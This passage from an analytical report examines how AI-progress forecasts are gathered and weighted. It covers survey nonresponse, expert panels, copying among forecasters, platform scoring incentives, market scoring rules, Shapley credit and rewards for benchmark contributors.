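| Industry researchers | 61% as common among responders as non-responders | Same median risk of human extinction as academics, 5% |
| Women | 66% as common among responders as non-responders | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
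| People with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to respond as average | No significant link between citations and dates |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as average | Those who studied there as undergraduates expected the milestone 11 years earlier |

The differences in participation are large, but most have little connection with the forecasts. A more worrying possibility is that people replied because of their opinions, and critics have mostly suspected that researchers who fear AI were keener to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* provides a good test of this by looking at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, few of whom would have joined to promote a cause. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

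However, some sceptics may have declined to respond. AI Impacts knows of a few who did, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up 10% of non-respondents. If they had all given a zero chance by 2047, and the other non-respondents had answered as the respondents did, the average would have dropped from 50% to about 46%. Such refusals would have to be far more common than the poll suggests to overturn the result.

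*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same extinction question to the audience of a talk at Harvard, with no attempt to control who joined. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The wording and date also differed slightly, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are unlikely to be representative of any wider group.

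The 2024 survey probably under-represents staff at leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts collects addresses. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't reveal this gap, because researchers who didn't publish there never received an invitation.

### An invited panel and an open crowd in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same AI experts repeatedly instead of drawing a fresh sample each time. As long as the members stay, a change in the median means that members have changed their minds. But any imbalance in the original recruitment carries over into every later round.

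Recruitment matters a great deal here because the experts disagree widely. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the panel's first results, the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. The median expert also expected slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies.

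The panel's membership can affect how a question resolves as well as the forecast. For one question, experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *introducing leap the longitudinal expert ai panel*, the institute first presented this figure as a probability, then corrected its report after readers objected. A panel with more company staff might forecast a different share in 2025 and also judge the scenario differently in 2030.

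In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts, the public and a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability on METR's tests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Because everyone answered the same question, these medians can be compared more directly than most forecasts from different groups.

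| Group | What they forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | "General AI", judged by a set of tests | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, late 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |

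Metaculus users seem to expect AGI about 20 years before the experts do, but the institute's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Wording alone can produce gaps of this size. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the researchers gave a date of 2098 instead of 2042.

The assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 has the opposite effect, making the experts' date earlier and the gap narrower. The median expert gave about an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists, so a median of 2050 under that assumption implies only about a 40% chance by 2050 overall. Some of the gap probably does reflect who takes part, since Metaculus users choose the questions they answer, but these numbers aren't enough to determine how much.

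A group also doesn't always lean the same way. Grace and colleagues report that in an earlier tournament by the institute, held in 2022, superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. In 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. The two questions cover different things, but the reversal is a reason not to correct a group's forecasts by a fixed amount.

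### How much each person counts

Suppose several people forecast the same quantity, and each forecast has an error with variance σ². Any two people's errors have correlation ρ, which is zero if they err independently and one if they always make the same error. Each person has a weight w, and the weights add up to one. The error variance of the weighted mean is then

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)Σw²]

The formula adds σ²Σw² from individual errors to ρσ²(1 − Σw²) from the overlap between pairs of people. For a given number of people, Σw² is smallest when all the weights are equal. Its inverse, 1/Σw², is the effective number of contributors, or the number of equally weighted people who would give the same Σw².

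Take 25 people, of whom one holds 40% of the weight, four hold 10% each and twenty hold 1% each. Then

Σw² = 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.202

and the effective number is 1/0.202, or about 5.

| Group | Effective number | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.1 | Variance if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people, unequal weights | 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.28σ² | 0.44σ² |
| 25 people, equal weights | 25 | 0.04σ² | 0.14σ² | 0.33σ² |
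| 1,000 people, equal weights | 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.10σ² | 0.30σ² |

Unequal weights increase error most when people err independently. When the correlation between people's errors (ρ) is 0.3, unequal weights raise the typical error (the square root of the variance) by only about 16%, because even equal weights leave most of the shared error in place. For the same reason, going from 25 people to 1,000 reduces the error very little. The unequal group with a correlation of 0.1 has a lower variance than the equal group with a correlation of 0.3, so finding people who make different mistakes can reduce error more than evening out the weights.

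The variance and the effective number both leave out any bias that everyone shares. If σ is 10 years and every member of the group tends to give a date 20 years too early, the typical error, including this bias, is about 21 years under either set of weights. If AI Impacts is right that optimism draws people into AI research, shared bias could matter more than everything in the table.

Participation in shared evidence bases can be very uneven. In Every Eval Ever, alphaXiv supplies 71% of the runs. Even if 30 other sources shared the rest equally, the effective number of sources would be just under two. The alphaXiv runs come from many different papers, though, so some of their errors may be independent. The old collection of AI predictions was much less skewed. The five people Grace found on both sides of the comparison accounted for a little over 10% of the entries.

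A count of forecasters doesn't show this kind of skew. Forecasting platforms could publish the effective number beside the count without needing to know who the forecasters are.

### How copying concentrates influence

Copying can make forecasters' influence unequal even when their official weights are equal. For example, the first of 25 equally weighted forecasters might post a forecast that everyone can see. If each of the other 24 then reports the midpoint between that forecast and their own private estimate, the first has 52% of the influence on the average and each of the others has 2%. The effective number of forecasters is 3.6, although the platform would calculate 25 from the official weights.

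Copying makes sense for each individual because it can make their own forecast more accurate, but it can also make the group's average less accurate. If private errors have a correlation of 0.3, forecasters who move halfway to the first forecast cut the error variance of their own forecasts from σ² to 0.65σ², but raise that of the group's average from 0.33σ² to 0.50σ². Some scoring systems add to the temptation by rewarding copying.

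The group also looks more certain than it should. The copiers' forecasts are only half as far apart as their private estimates, so a reader who treats close agreement as a sign of accuracy will trust the aggregate more even as it becomes less accurate.

Forecasters can make the same errors without seeing one another's answers. AI Impacts' invitations linked to its past surveys, so respondents could look up the previously forecast date before giving their own. In the institute's 2026 survey, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected the longest 80% time horizon to be between 3 and 3.5 hours at the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The same three groups had disagreed by nine years about eight-hour tasks. A common starting figure and a short forecast period probably explain much of their agreement about the time horizon.

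### When a small group does better

Equal participation isn't always best. Suppose five skilled forecasters each have half the error variance of an ordinary member, with the same correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Their average has an error variance of 0.22σ², which is lower than that of the average of 25 ordinary members, or even a million. The five would still be more accurate than the 25 if their individual error variance were at least about 26% lower than an ordinary member's.

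This advantage disappears if the skilled forecasters think too much alike. With a correlation of 0.6, the five have a variance of 0.34σ², slightly higher than that of the 25 ordinary people. A platform that picks its top scorers may well get such a group, particularly if they all did well by using the same method.

Superforecasters are the main real-world example of selection by skill. Their tournament records are good evidence that some people are consistently better at forecasting, but those tournaments mostly asked about events a few months or years away. Few long-range AI questions have resolved, so their accuracy on AGI dates is still unknown. Even the result of the question about time horizons at the end of 2026 will hardly show which group forecasts better, because the groups' medians are so close.

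The same reasoning can justify unequal weights within a group, but seldom weights as unequal as those in the example. If errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to each person's error variance. The leading forecaster's typical error would have to be less than a sixth of an ordinary member's to justify 40 times the weight.

### Reweighting, recruitment and blind first forecasts

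Reweighting gives more weight to under-represented groups. In the 2023 survey, people who had studied in Asia supplied about 39% of the answers on when machines would outperform humans at every task. If they were 84% as likely as average to respond, their true share would be about 46%. Their forecasts were 11 years earlier than those of other respondents, so correcting for the missing seven percentage points would move the average date less than one year earlier.

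That is reassuring, but it corrects only for a trait that Grace and colleagues could look up. Readers in the discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* disagreed about how much a 15% response rate undermines the results. Reweighting by region or gender can't settle that if people's opinions affect whether they reply.

Reweighting also works poorly when a group is almost absent. Suppose people from leading AI companies should make up a fifth of a panel of 100, but only two members come from those companies. Giving those two 10% of the weight each lowers the effective number from 100 to about 38 and leaves two people to represent an entire industry. Replacing 18 of the other members with people from those companies would fix the balance and keep the effective number at 100.

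Broader recruitment doesn't always change the forecast. In 2023, AI Impacts invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two. Forecasts of when machines would outperform humans at every task differed by only about three months between respondents from the two original venues and those from the four new ones. The expansion gave a more precise estimate of what conference authors think, but it didn't bring in many people who think differently. The next $50 payments would be better spent on recruiting company staff who no longer publish.

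Organisers can deal with copying by collecting blind first forecasts, which each person submits before seeing anyone else's, and saving them. In the example with 25 people, averaging these saved forecasts would avoid the loss of accuracy that copying caused.

Forecasters can still learn from one another afterwards. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by two MIT groups in which 272 experts rated AI risks anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revised their ratings, over three rounds in late 2025. The experts still disagreed about priorities at the end, and no risk appeared on more than 27% of their top-three lists. Some of that disagreement would probably have survived an open discussion, so the result is only weak evidence for the method.

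A second round is most useful when some people have information that others lack. METR added a new model to its results on 8 May 2026, towards the end of the institute's survey, so forecasters who had answered in April could not have taken it into account. If organisers publish both rounds, users can see the independent estimates as well as the effect of the new information. Blind forecasts can still share errors, for instance if the forecasters read the same Metaculus median that morning.

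## How scores and markets measure a forecaster's contribution

Most forecasting platforms reward people for being more accurate than other forecasters, which can conflict with rewarding them for making the aggregate forecast more accurate. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes this conflict on Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell.

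### When sharing evidence costs points

Suppose five people give an event a 50% chance, and one of them, Ana, finds evidence that justifies 80%. Metaculus would compare them by Peer score, which is based on the log score. A forecaster's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Their Peer score is 100 times the difference between their log score and the average of everyone else's.

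If Ana keeps the evidence to herself and the event happens, she scores 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.5) = +47, while the group's median forecast stays at 50%. If she posts the evidence and everyone moves to 80%, the median improves, but all five people score zero, which leaves Ana 47 points worse off than if she had kept it to herself.

Forecasters seem to have noticed that sharing their reasoning may not benefit them. Sempere and Lawsen found that the median forecaster among the top ten on Metaculus' leaderboard had commented on about 9% of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". After a disappointing first round in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant.

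The comment rates are only suggestive, since writing comments also takes time and nobody compared the rates with those under a different scoring rule. Forecasters also have reasons to share their arguments, since other people may find flaws in them, and a strong forecaster who enters 100% without comment has already revealed a good deal. But people who share freely will tend to fall behind people who only read, so the leaderboard may gradually fill with people who share less.

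Rivals can also profit by spreading false evidence. Sempere and Lawsen cite a dubious 2017 poll that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. After the poll, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Sempere and Lawsen did not think this problem was urgent on forecasting sites, which were small and had modest prizes.

### Skipping questions and copying the crowd

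Some platforms use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows the true probability q and reports it can expect a score of q(1 − q).

Suppose Ben's average Brier score is 0.09. On a question with a true probability of 30%, his expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so he should expect answering to worsen his average even if he knows the probability exactly. To protect the average, he should answer only if the probability is below 10% or above 90%. If he enters 40% on any question, his average gets worse whatever happens, because the best score he can get is 0.16.

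Ranking people by how far they beat the crowd on average doesn't solve this. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and Ben knows it won't happen, he can beat the crowd by only 0.05² = 0.0025. Good forecasters typically beat it by more than 0.05, so Ben would rank higher by skipping the question. This discourages people from answering questions about unlikely AI disasters, where the difference between 5% and nearly zero matters a great deal.

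If a platform instead adds up the margins, people gain by answering every question, including those they know nothing about. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80%. Their Brier scores average 0.31 whether or not the event happens. Someone who copies the average forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which beats that average by 0.06, without thinking about the question. The Brier score penalises large errors disproportionately, so the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average.

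One of the paper's two authors, then a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought that someone who always copied the median could reach the top 100 within a few months. Copied forecasts also tend to stay unchanged when news arrives, because people who didn't think about a question rarely come back to update it.

### Prizes and early resolution

Prizes for the top few places encourage exaggeration, because a forecaster who agrees with everyone else rarely wins. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions faced 30 others. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she forecast honestly and 17.3% of the time when she misreported her uncertainty on two questions. In a similar simulation, the advantage of distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared after about ten questions.

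Good Judgment Open had a different fault. It averaged a forecaster's scores only over the time before a question resolved. Suppose a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes within two weeks and otherwise resolves no after a year. If it resolves yes early, the first two weeks make up the whole score, but if it resolves no, they make up only 2/52 of it. The best opening forecast is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

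even though the true probability is 10%. The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and that its professional superforecasters used a separate platform with a proper scoring rule. However, it recruited superforecasters from the top 2% on the public site, where the faulty rule helped to determine who they were.

### What Metaculus has changed

Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked people mainly by points that combined accuracy relative to a fixed baseline with accuracy relative to other forecasters. It now reports these separately, as a Baseline score and a Peer score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a tournament method introduced in March 2024. The table compares the current rules with the remedies that Sempere and Lawsen proposed.

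| Problem | Proposed remedy | Metaculus' current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping questions | Require all answers, or treat a blank as the crowd's forecast | Tournament ranks use the sum of Peer scores, and a blank counts as zero |
| Copying the crowd | Treat a blank as the crowd's forecast | Many tournament questions hide the crowd's forecast at first |
| Exaggerating to win a prize | Hold a lottery with more tickets for better scores, or use more questions | Prize shares are proportional to the square of the summed Peer scores |
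| Early resolution | Average over the scheduled life of the question | The same, as in 2021 |
| Withholding evidence | Score groups, reward useful comments, or include the aggregate's accuracy in each person's score | Peer scores remain relative |

The change to summed scores gives Ben a reason to answer the 5% question. If everyone else says 5% and he enters 0.1%, the lowest forecast that Metaculus accepts, he gains about 5 points when the event doesn't happen. For comparison, the median Peer score on yes-or-no questions was 2 as of November 2023.

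Forecasters can still earn points by copying when the crowd's forecast is visible. If the other three forecasts are 20%, 50% and 80%, someone who copies the middle one gets a Peer score of +15 whatever happens. Metaculus acknowledges that copying can earn decent scores and hides the crowd's forecast for this reason. Its "spot" scores count only the forecast that stands at a particular moment, usually when the crowd's forecast is revealed, so copying after that moment earns nothing.

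Metaculus divides prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that Metaculus wanted to reward the best forecasters while encouraging others to take part. Three people with totals of 100, 200 and 300 points would receive 7%, 29% and 64% of the money. Squaring favours gambles. An even chance of 0 or 200 points is worth twice as much as a certain 100, because the squares average 20,000 instead of 10,000. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, where one gamble does matter less.

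None of this rewards Ana for sharing her evidence. The Peer scores on each question add up to zero, so sharing evidence cannot raise the total. Her Baseline score, which compares her with chance, would be +68 whether or not others saw the evidence. Baseline scoring therefore removes the direct penalty for sharing, but she may still lose her place on the leaderboard.

Sempere and Lawsen's collaborative rule would reward Ana for sharing. It combines a forecaster's own Brier score with the aggregate's, measured against a starting forecast supplied by the organisers. With equal weights, Ana's total would be 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 if she kept quiet and 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 if she shared, and lower is better. But the organisers would have to pay according to these scores directly. If they used the scores to divide a fixed prize, Ana would again be helping her competitors. Few sponsors will like paying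 directly, because they can't know the tournament's total cost in advance.

### Paying for a change in the forecast

A market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, pays people for improving the forecast that is already there. Anyone can change the current probability. In the logarithmic version, each change earns

b × ln(new probability / old probability)

for the outcome that occurs, where b sets the size of the payments. Suppose b is 1 and three traders in turn move an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.9, then back to 0.8.

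| Change | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.182 | −0.223 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.405 | −1.386 |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | −0.118 | 0.693 |
| Total | 0.470 | −0.916 |

The total, ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470, depends only on the starting and final probabilities. Each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, according to *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), so the sponsor covers only the overall improvement. If a yes-or-no question starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or about $69 when b is $100.

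The trader who moved the forecast from 0.9 to 0.8 lost money when the event happened but may still have been right. If the true probability was 0.8, the expected payment was 0.8 × (−0.118) + 0.2 × 0.693 = +0.044. It takes many questions to tell such a trader from one who was wrong.

Copying earns nothing in this market, because leaving the probability at 0.8 pays ln(0.8/0.8) = 0. A trader loses nothing by sharing her evidence after her last trade, but if Ana posts hers before trading, somebody else can move the probability first and take the whole payment.

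### When two people bring the same fact

Suppose Ana and Ben independently discover the same fact, which moves a forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, and the event happens. The improvement is worth 0.470 in total. There are at least three reasonable ways to divide the credit.

**Credit by order** gives each person credit for the improvement they made when they arrived. The market uses this rule, so whoever comes first gets 0.470 and the other gets nothing.

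A person's **leave-one-out credit** is the value of the group's forecast minus the value it would have had without that person. If Ana and Ben bring the same fact, removing either one leaves the forecast unchanged. Each gets zero credit, even though the forecast would not have improved if both had been absent.

**The Shapley value**, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages a person's credit over every possible order of arrival. Ana comes first in half the orders and second in the other half, so she gets (0.470 + 0)/2 = 0.235, and so does Ben.

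The rules also differ when the facts are useful only together, for example when neither fact moves the forecast alone but the two together move it from 0.5 to 0.8.

| Rule | Same fact: first and second person | Facts useful only together: first and second person | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit by order | 0.470 and 0 | 0 and 0.470 | Arriving when the forecast can move |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 0.470 and 0.470 | Being hard to replace |
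| Shapley value | 0.235 and 0.235 | 0.235 and 0.235 | Average usefulness across all orders |

Leave-one-out credit adds up to zero in one case and to twice the real improvement in the other. Shapley values always add up to the total improvement. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) lists two further properties: interchangeable people get equal credit, and someone who never changes the result gets none.

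The Shapley value can take a lot of computation. An exact answer for 25 forecasters requires the value of the forecast for each of the more than 33 million possible groups. The Shapley value is also open to abuse. If Ana reports her fact through two accounts, the 0.470 is split three ways and she gets two of the shares, or 0.313.

All three calculations assume that Ben's report adds nothing to Ana's. In practice, independent confirmation often makes people more confident. If Ben's report moved the forecast from 0.8 to 0.85, he would earn ln(0.85/0.8) = 0.061 even when credit is assigned by order of arrival.

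### A bad forecast that improves the average

*Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) applies leave-one-out and Shapley credit to real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. It uses data from a US hub that combined forecasts from more than 90 research groups, and calculates how much each group's model improved the combined forecast.

One of their examples is a four-week-ahead forecast of deaths for Massachusetts in November 2021. Three models scored 20.4, 38.5 and 123.4 on an error measure where lower is better. The worst model mattered more to the combined forecast than the two better ones because it was the only model that predicted too many deaths. Most of the others predicted slightly too few, so it offset part of their shared error.

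For example, suppose the true value is 100, three people forecast 90 and a fourth forecasts 120. The average is 97.5. Without the fourth person it would be 90, which is four times as far from the true value. Without any one of the other three it would be 100. Leave-one-out credit is therefore positive for the fourth person, who was the least accurate, and negative for the other three.

On a single question, the fourth person might just be lucky. Kim and colleagues average the credit over many forecasts, which shows whether a model regularly corrects the others. Even then, the credit depends on who else is in the group. If three more people who overestimate join, the fourth person's unchanged forecast could make the group's forecast worse.

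In the forecast market described in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025), payments depend on each seller's own accuracy, so they can differ from the seller's influence on the buyer's combined forecast. One seller earned almost as much as the best, although the buyer gave part of that seller's forecast little weight for most of the year. Another had large weights but came eighth in total payments. Leave-one-out or Shapley payments would reflect influence better, but they can't satisfy all the conditions the market's designers wanted, including paying out exactly the amount collected.

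### Weighting people by past contribution

Past contributions can also help improve forecasts. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this on a website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 events in politics, business and other fields. They calculated the average leave-one-out contribution of each of the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events. They dropped everyone whose contribution was negative and weighted the remaining 220 or so in proportion to their contributions. For each event, they used contributions calculated only from the other events.

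The score in the table runs from 0 to 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 75.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for all 420 | 83.7 |
| Equal weights for positive contributors only | 86.5 |
| Positive contributors weighted by contribution | 88.3 |
| All 420 weighted by their own past accuracy | 77.4 |
| Best 220 weighted by their own past accuracy | 80.1 |

Weighting forecasters by contribution, which is high for people who are right when the crowd is wrong, closed 28% of the gap between the simple average and a perfect score. Dropping the negative contributors alone produced more than half of that gain. Weighting people by their own accuracy made the forecast worse than a simple average. Budescu and Chen explain that forecasters mostly succeed and fail on the same events, so a good record may not show much about what someone adds.

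The size of the gain depends on the measure, and it was only 7% with a logarithmic score. Budescu and Chen also report a 39% improvement on 90 later events, but the average scores for those events, 83.6 and 87.9, give 26% by their earlier formula. The weighted forecast did better on 71 of the 90 events, which is good evidence that the method works. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a multiyear geopolitical tournament.

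Results were weaker for professional forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. For inflation, contribution weights raised the average score from 57.9 to 61.0, compared with 57.2 for spreading the probability evenly over all the possible ranges. For economic growth, they raised it from 53.4 to 54.5, which is still worse than spreading the probability evenly. Weighting can help when some members of a group have relevant knowledge, but it can't help much when none of them do.

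### When traders hold information back

Under a market scoring rule, people who can trade only once do best by reporting what they believe. If they can trade again later, they may gain by waiting, or by moving the probability the wrong way and profiting when others follow. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, showed that these incentives depend on how the traders' information is related.

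Suppose customers trade in a prediction market on whether a factory used good materials, and each knows only whether their own product broke. The quality of the materials affects every product, but once it is known, learning that one product broke doesn't help predict whether another did. Traders with this kind of information all reveal what they know as soon as they can. In an election, by contrast, each voter knows their own vote, the votes are independent, and together they decide the result. When traders hold this kind of information, revealing it honestly and immediately is no longer a stable strategy.

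*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) describes this more generally. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, like a barometer reading and a cloudy sky for someone predicting rain. They are complements if each is worth more once the other is known, like temperature and dew point, which predict rain well only in combination. Traders reveal strong substitutes as soon as possible and hold back strong complements for as long as possible.

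Suppose an AI company will start a huge training run only if it has both enough chips and enough power. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being met, so the market starts at 25%. Ana knows whether the company has enough chips, and Ben knows whether it has enough power. The table shows the expected payments if both trade honestly, and in two other situations for comparison.

| What the two traders know | Expected payment for going first | Expected payment for going second |
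|---|---|---|
| The same tip, which is right 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0 |
| Separate tips, each right 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0.126 |
| Chips and power, both needed | 0.216 | 0.347 |

In the example of the chips and the power, whoever trades second expects to earn 60% more, so Ana and Ben each want the other to go first, and the public forecast stays at 25% while they wait. Gao, Zhang and Chen proved in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* that traders with independent pieces of information hold them back until the others have finished trading. They compare such information to the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami, in which people behaved largely as the theory predicts when everyone knew the trading order.

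Chen and colleagues suggest making payments shrink over time, so that waiting costs money. The market's forecast then moves ever closer to the one that all the information supports, although traders may still bluff in the meantime. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, designed markets in which traders always do best by being honest, but the sponsor must accept a larger possible loss.

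Racing also has a downside. In the model from *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020), traders work harder to be quick when most of the value goes to the earliest report. If five people race to find the same published compute figure, four of them have wasted their effort.

### Distant forecasts, datasets and reviews

The rules in this section can't score a forecast until the question resolves, so they work best on questions that resolve within months. At 5% interest, a payment of 0.470 that arrives in 30 years is worth 0.109 today. Even five years can be too long. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading CSET-Foretell forecaster who would gain many points if a question resolved yes and did not expect to care about the points by the time it could resolve no.

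Contribution weights also need many resolved questions from the same people. Budescu and Chen required at least ten, and thought that measuring anyone properly takes a substantial number of events. A forecaster who works on the arrival of human-level AI may never see ten such questions resolve. Organisers could instead pay people for predicting what the crowd will think in a year, but then nobody would be paid less for a mistake that everyone shares.

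Markets don't directly reward people for supplying data. Suppose a volunteer discovers that a database understates a model's training compute by a factor of ten, and her correction moves a market from 0.5 to 0.8. The first trader to read the correction can earn 0.470, while she earns nothing unless she trades before reporting the error. She therefore has a reason to delay a correction that other users need as soon as possible. One correction can also improve dozens of forecasts, so no single market will reflect its full value.

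In principle, the Shapley value could give her a share of the credit. Someone would have to work out what each forecast would have been without her correction, which is nearly impossible when people have read the database, talked to one another and then used their judgement. This is much easier for a published forecasting model, because anyone can rerun it with different inputs. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* uses the Shapley value to divide the error in a forecast of loan losses among three component models, which takes only eight combinations. The error can't be divided until the actual losses are known.

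Reviews fit this kind of scoring least well. A reviewer who spends a week confirming that an estimate is right leaves the forecast at 0.8 and earns ln(0.8/0.8) = 0, though readers now have better reason to trust the estimate. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw and moves the forecast from 0.8 back to 0.5 loses 0.470 if the event happens anyway. Good reviewers would earn a positive total over hundreds of questions, but most review only a few models.

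Platforms can reward such work with measures that don't depend on an outcome. Metaculus, for example, ranks question writers by how many forecasters their questions attract. This encourages people to write questions others want to answer, but a popular question can still have poor resolution criteria.

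## How authorship, citation and payment credit contributors

Scoring rules reward people for changing a forecast, so they leave much of the work that goes into a shared evidence base unrewarded, such as writing test questions or converting score files. Maintainers reward this work with co-authorship, money or a line in the acknowledgements.

### Co-authorship for accepted work

BIG-bench offered authorship to contributors before Humanity's Last Exam did. Researchers at Google invited others to contribute tests for language models, and people whose tasks passed review could join the paper as authors. The 2022 paper describes 204 tasks and lists about 450 authors alphabetically by first name, so contributing more tasks did not move anyone up the list. Such offers are still common. For the MRL workshop's *Global PIQA Benchmark*, a test of physical common sense, researchers wrote questions in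 languages they knew well, and everyone who wrote an accepted submission could join the paper.

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam also used the order of authors' names as a reward. *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety's 2024 call for questions, offered co-authorship for a single accepted question and added: "The more questions accepted, the higher your name will appear." Phan and colleagues list the organising team first, then the question writers by number of accepted questions. Tung Nguyen of Texas A&M University is second among the question writers. In February 2026, after *Nature* had published the paper, Texas A&M University (2026) publicised Nguyen's part in it, and such publicity can help a career more than a small prize would.

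Co-authorship on this scale does not mean that people worked together. One question writer jokes on a personal website about now having an Erdős number of 3, which means being three steps of co-authorship away from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The connection is through Richard Stanley, another of the exam's many authors.

Every Eval Ever credits contributors at three levels. Their names appear in the files' change history, in a contributor list, and, for "substantive contributions" to a release, as authors on the release paper. Batzner and colleagues do not define "substantive" or give a minimum number of records. They plan to put the criteria for later releases in the contributor guide, but the copy printed with their paper covers only file formats and procedures.

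That paper marks four of its 48 authors with an asterisk, nine with a diamond and eight with a dagger, and leaves 27 unmarked. By the usual conventions, the asterisk probably marks joint lead authors and the dagger senior advisers. Without a fixed threshold, maintainers can give one difficult converter as much credit as thousands of simple records, but a newcomer can't tell in advance whether 50 records will be enough. A fixed number would solve that problem but would encourage people to stop once they reached it.

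### Prizes and payment per item

Humanity's Last Exam split its $500,000 prize pool equally between the best 50 questions, which earned $5,000 each, and the next 500, which earned $500 each. The organisers could judge questions on quality or novelty, and questions in the private set were also eligible. The order of authors' names depended instead on how many questions each contributor had accepted. The contributor with the Erdős number had 14 questions accepted and won $500 in total.

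Question writers for forecasting contests earn less. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* offered $150 to $700 to each of the top ten contributors of questions for 2026. The previous contest had 33 questions and more than 4,500 forecasters, so a good question could reach many people. Turning an idea into a usable question can take a lot of work. In the announcement's example, "Will Congress do a good job?" becomes a question about whether its approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December, and then whether it will be above 40% in the first update that a named newspaper's tracker publishes after that date. The prizes are for suggesting questions, not for checking or resolving them. The blog's author jokes that Metaculus now does all the work on the contest and gives him the credit.

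If contributors earn a fixed reward for each accepted item, they may earn the most by submitting many hasty ones. Suppose two people each spend 20 hours writing questions for a benchmark. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Careful writer | Hasty writer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per question | 5 | 1 |
| Questions submitted | 4 | 20 |
| Share accepted | 60% | 15% |
| Questions accepted | 2.4 | 3 |
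| Accepted questions with wrong answers | 0.12 (5%) | 1.2 (40%) |
| Sound questions | 2.28 | 1.8 |

The hasty writer earns 25% more but gives the benchmark fewer sound questions, ten times as many wrong answers and five times as many submissions to review. Maintainers could instead pay after an audit and withhold the reward for any question the auditors find faulty. The careful writer would then earn more if the auditors found at least 56% of the wrong answers. Contributors would wait longer for payment, but they would have a reason to check their own work.

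The evidence on real benchmarks is thin. Experts dispute about 15% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI paid $300 to $1,000 per problem depending on quality, plus $2,000 a month to full-time contributors, according to a job advertisement quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. At those rates, the first 300 problems would have cost between $90,000 and $300,000, not counting the monthly payments. Higher pay for better problems didn't prevent errors. But the two error rates measure different things, and FrontierMath's problems take much longer to check, so the comparison can't show which form of payment works better.

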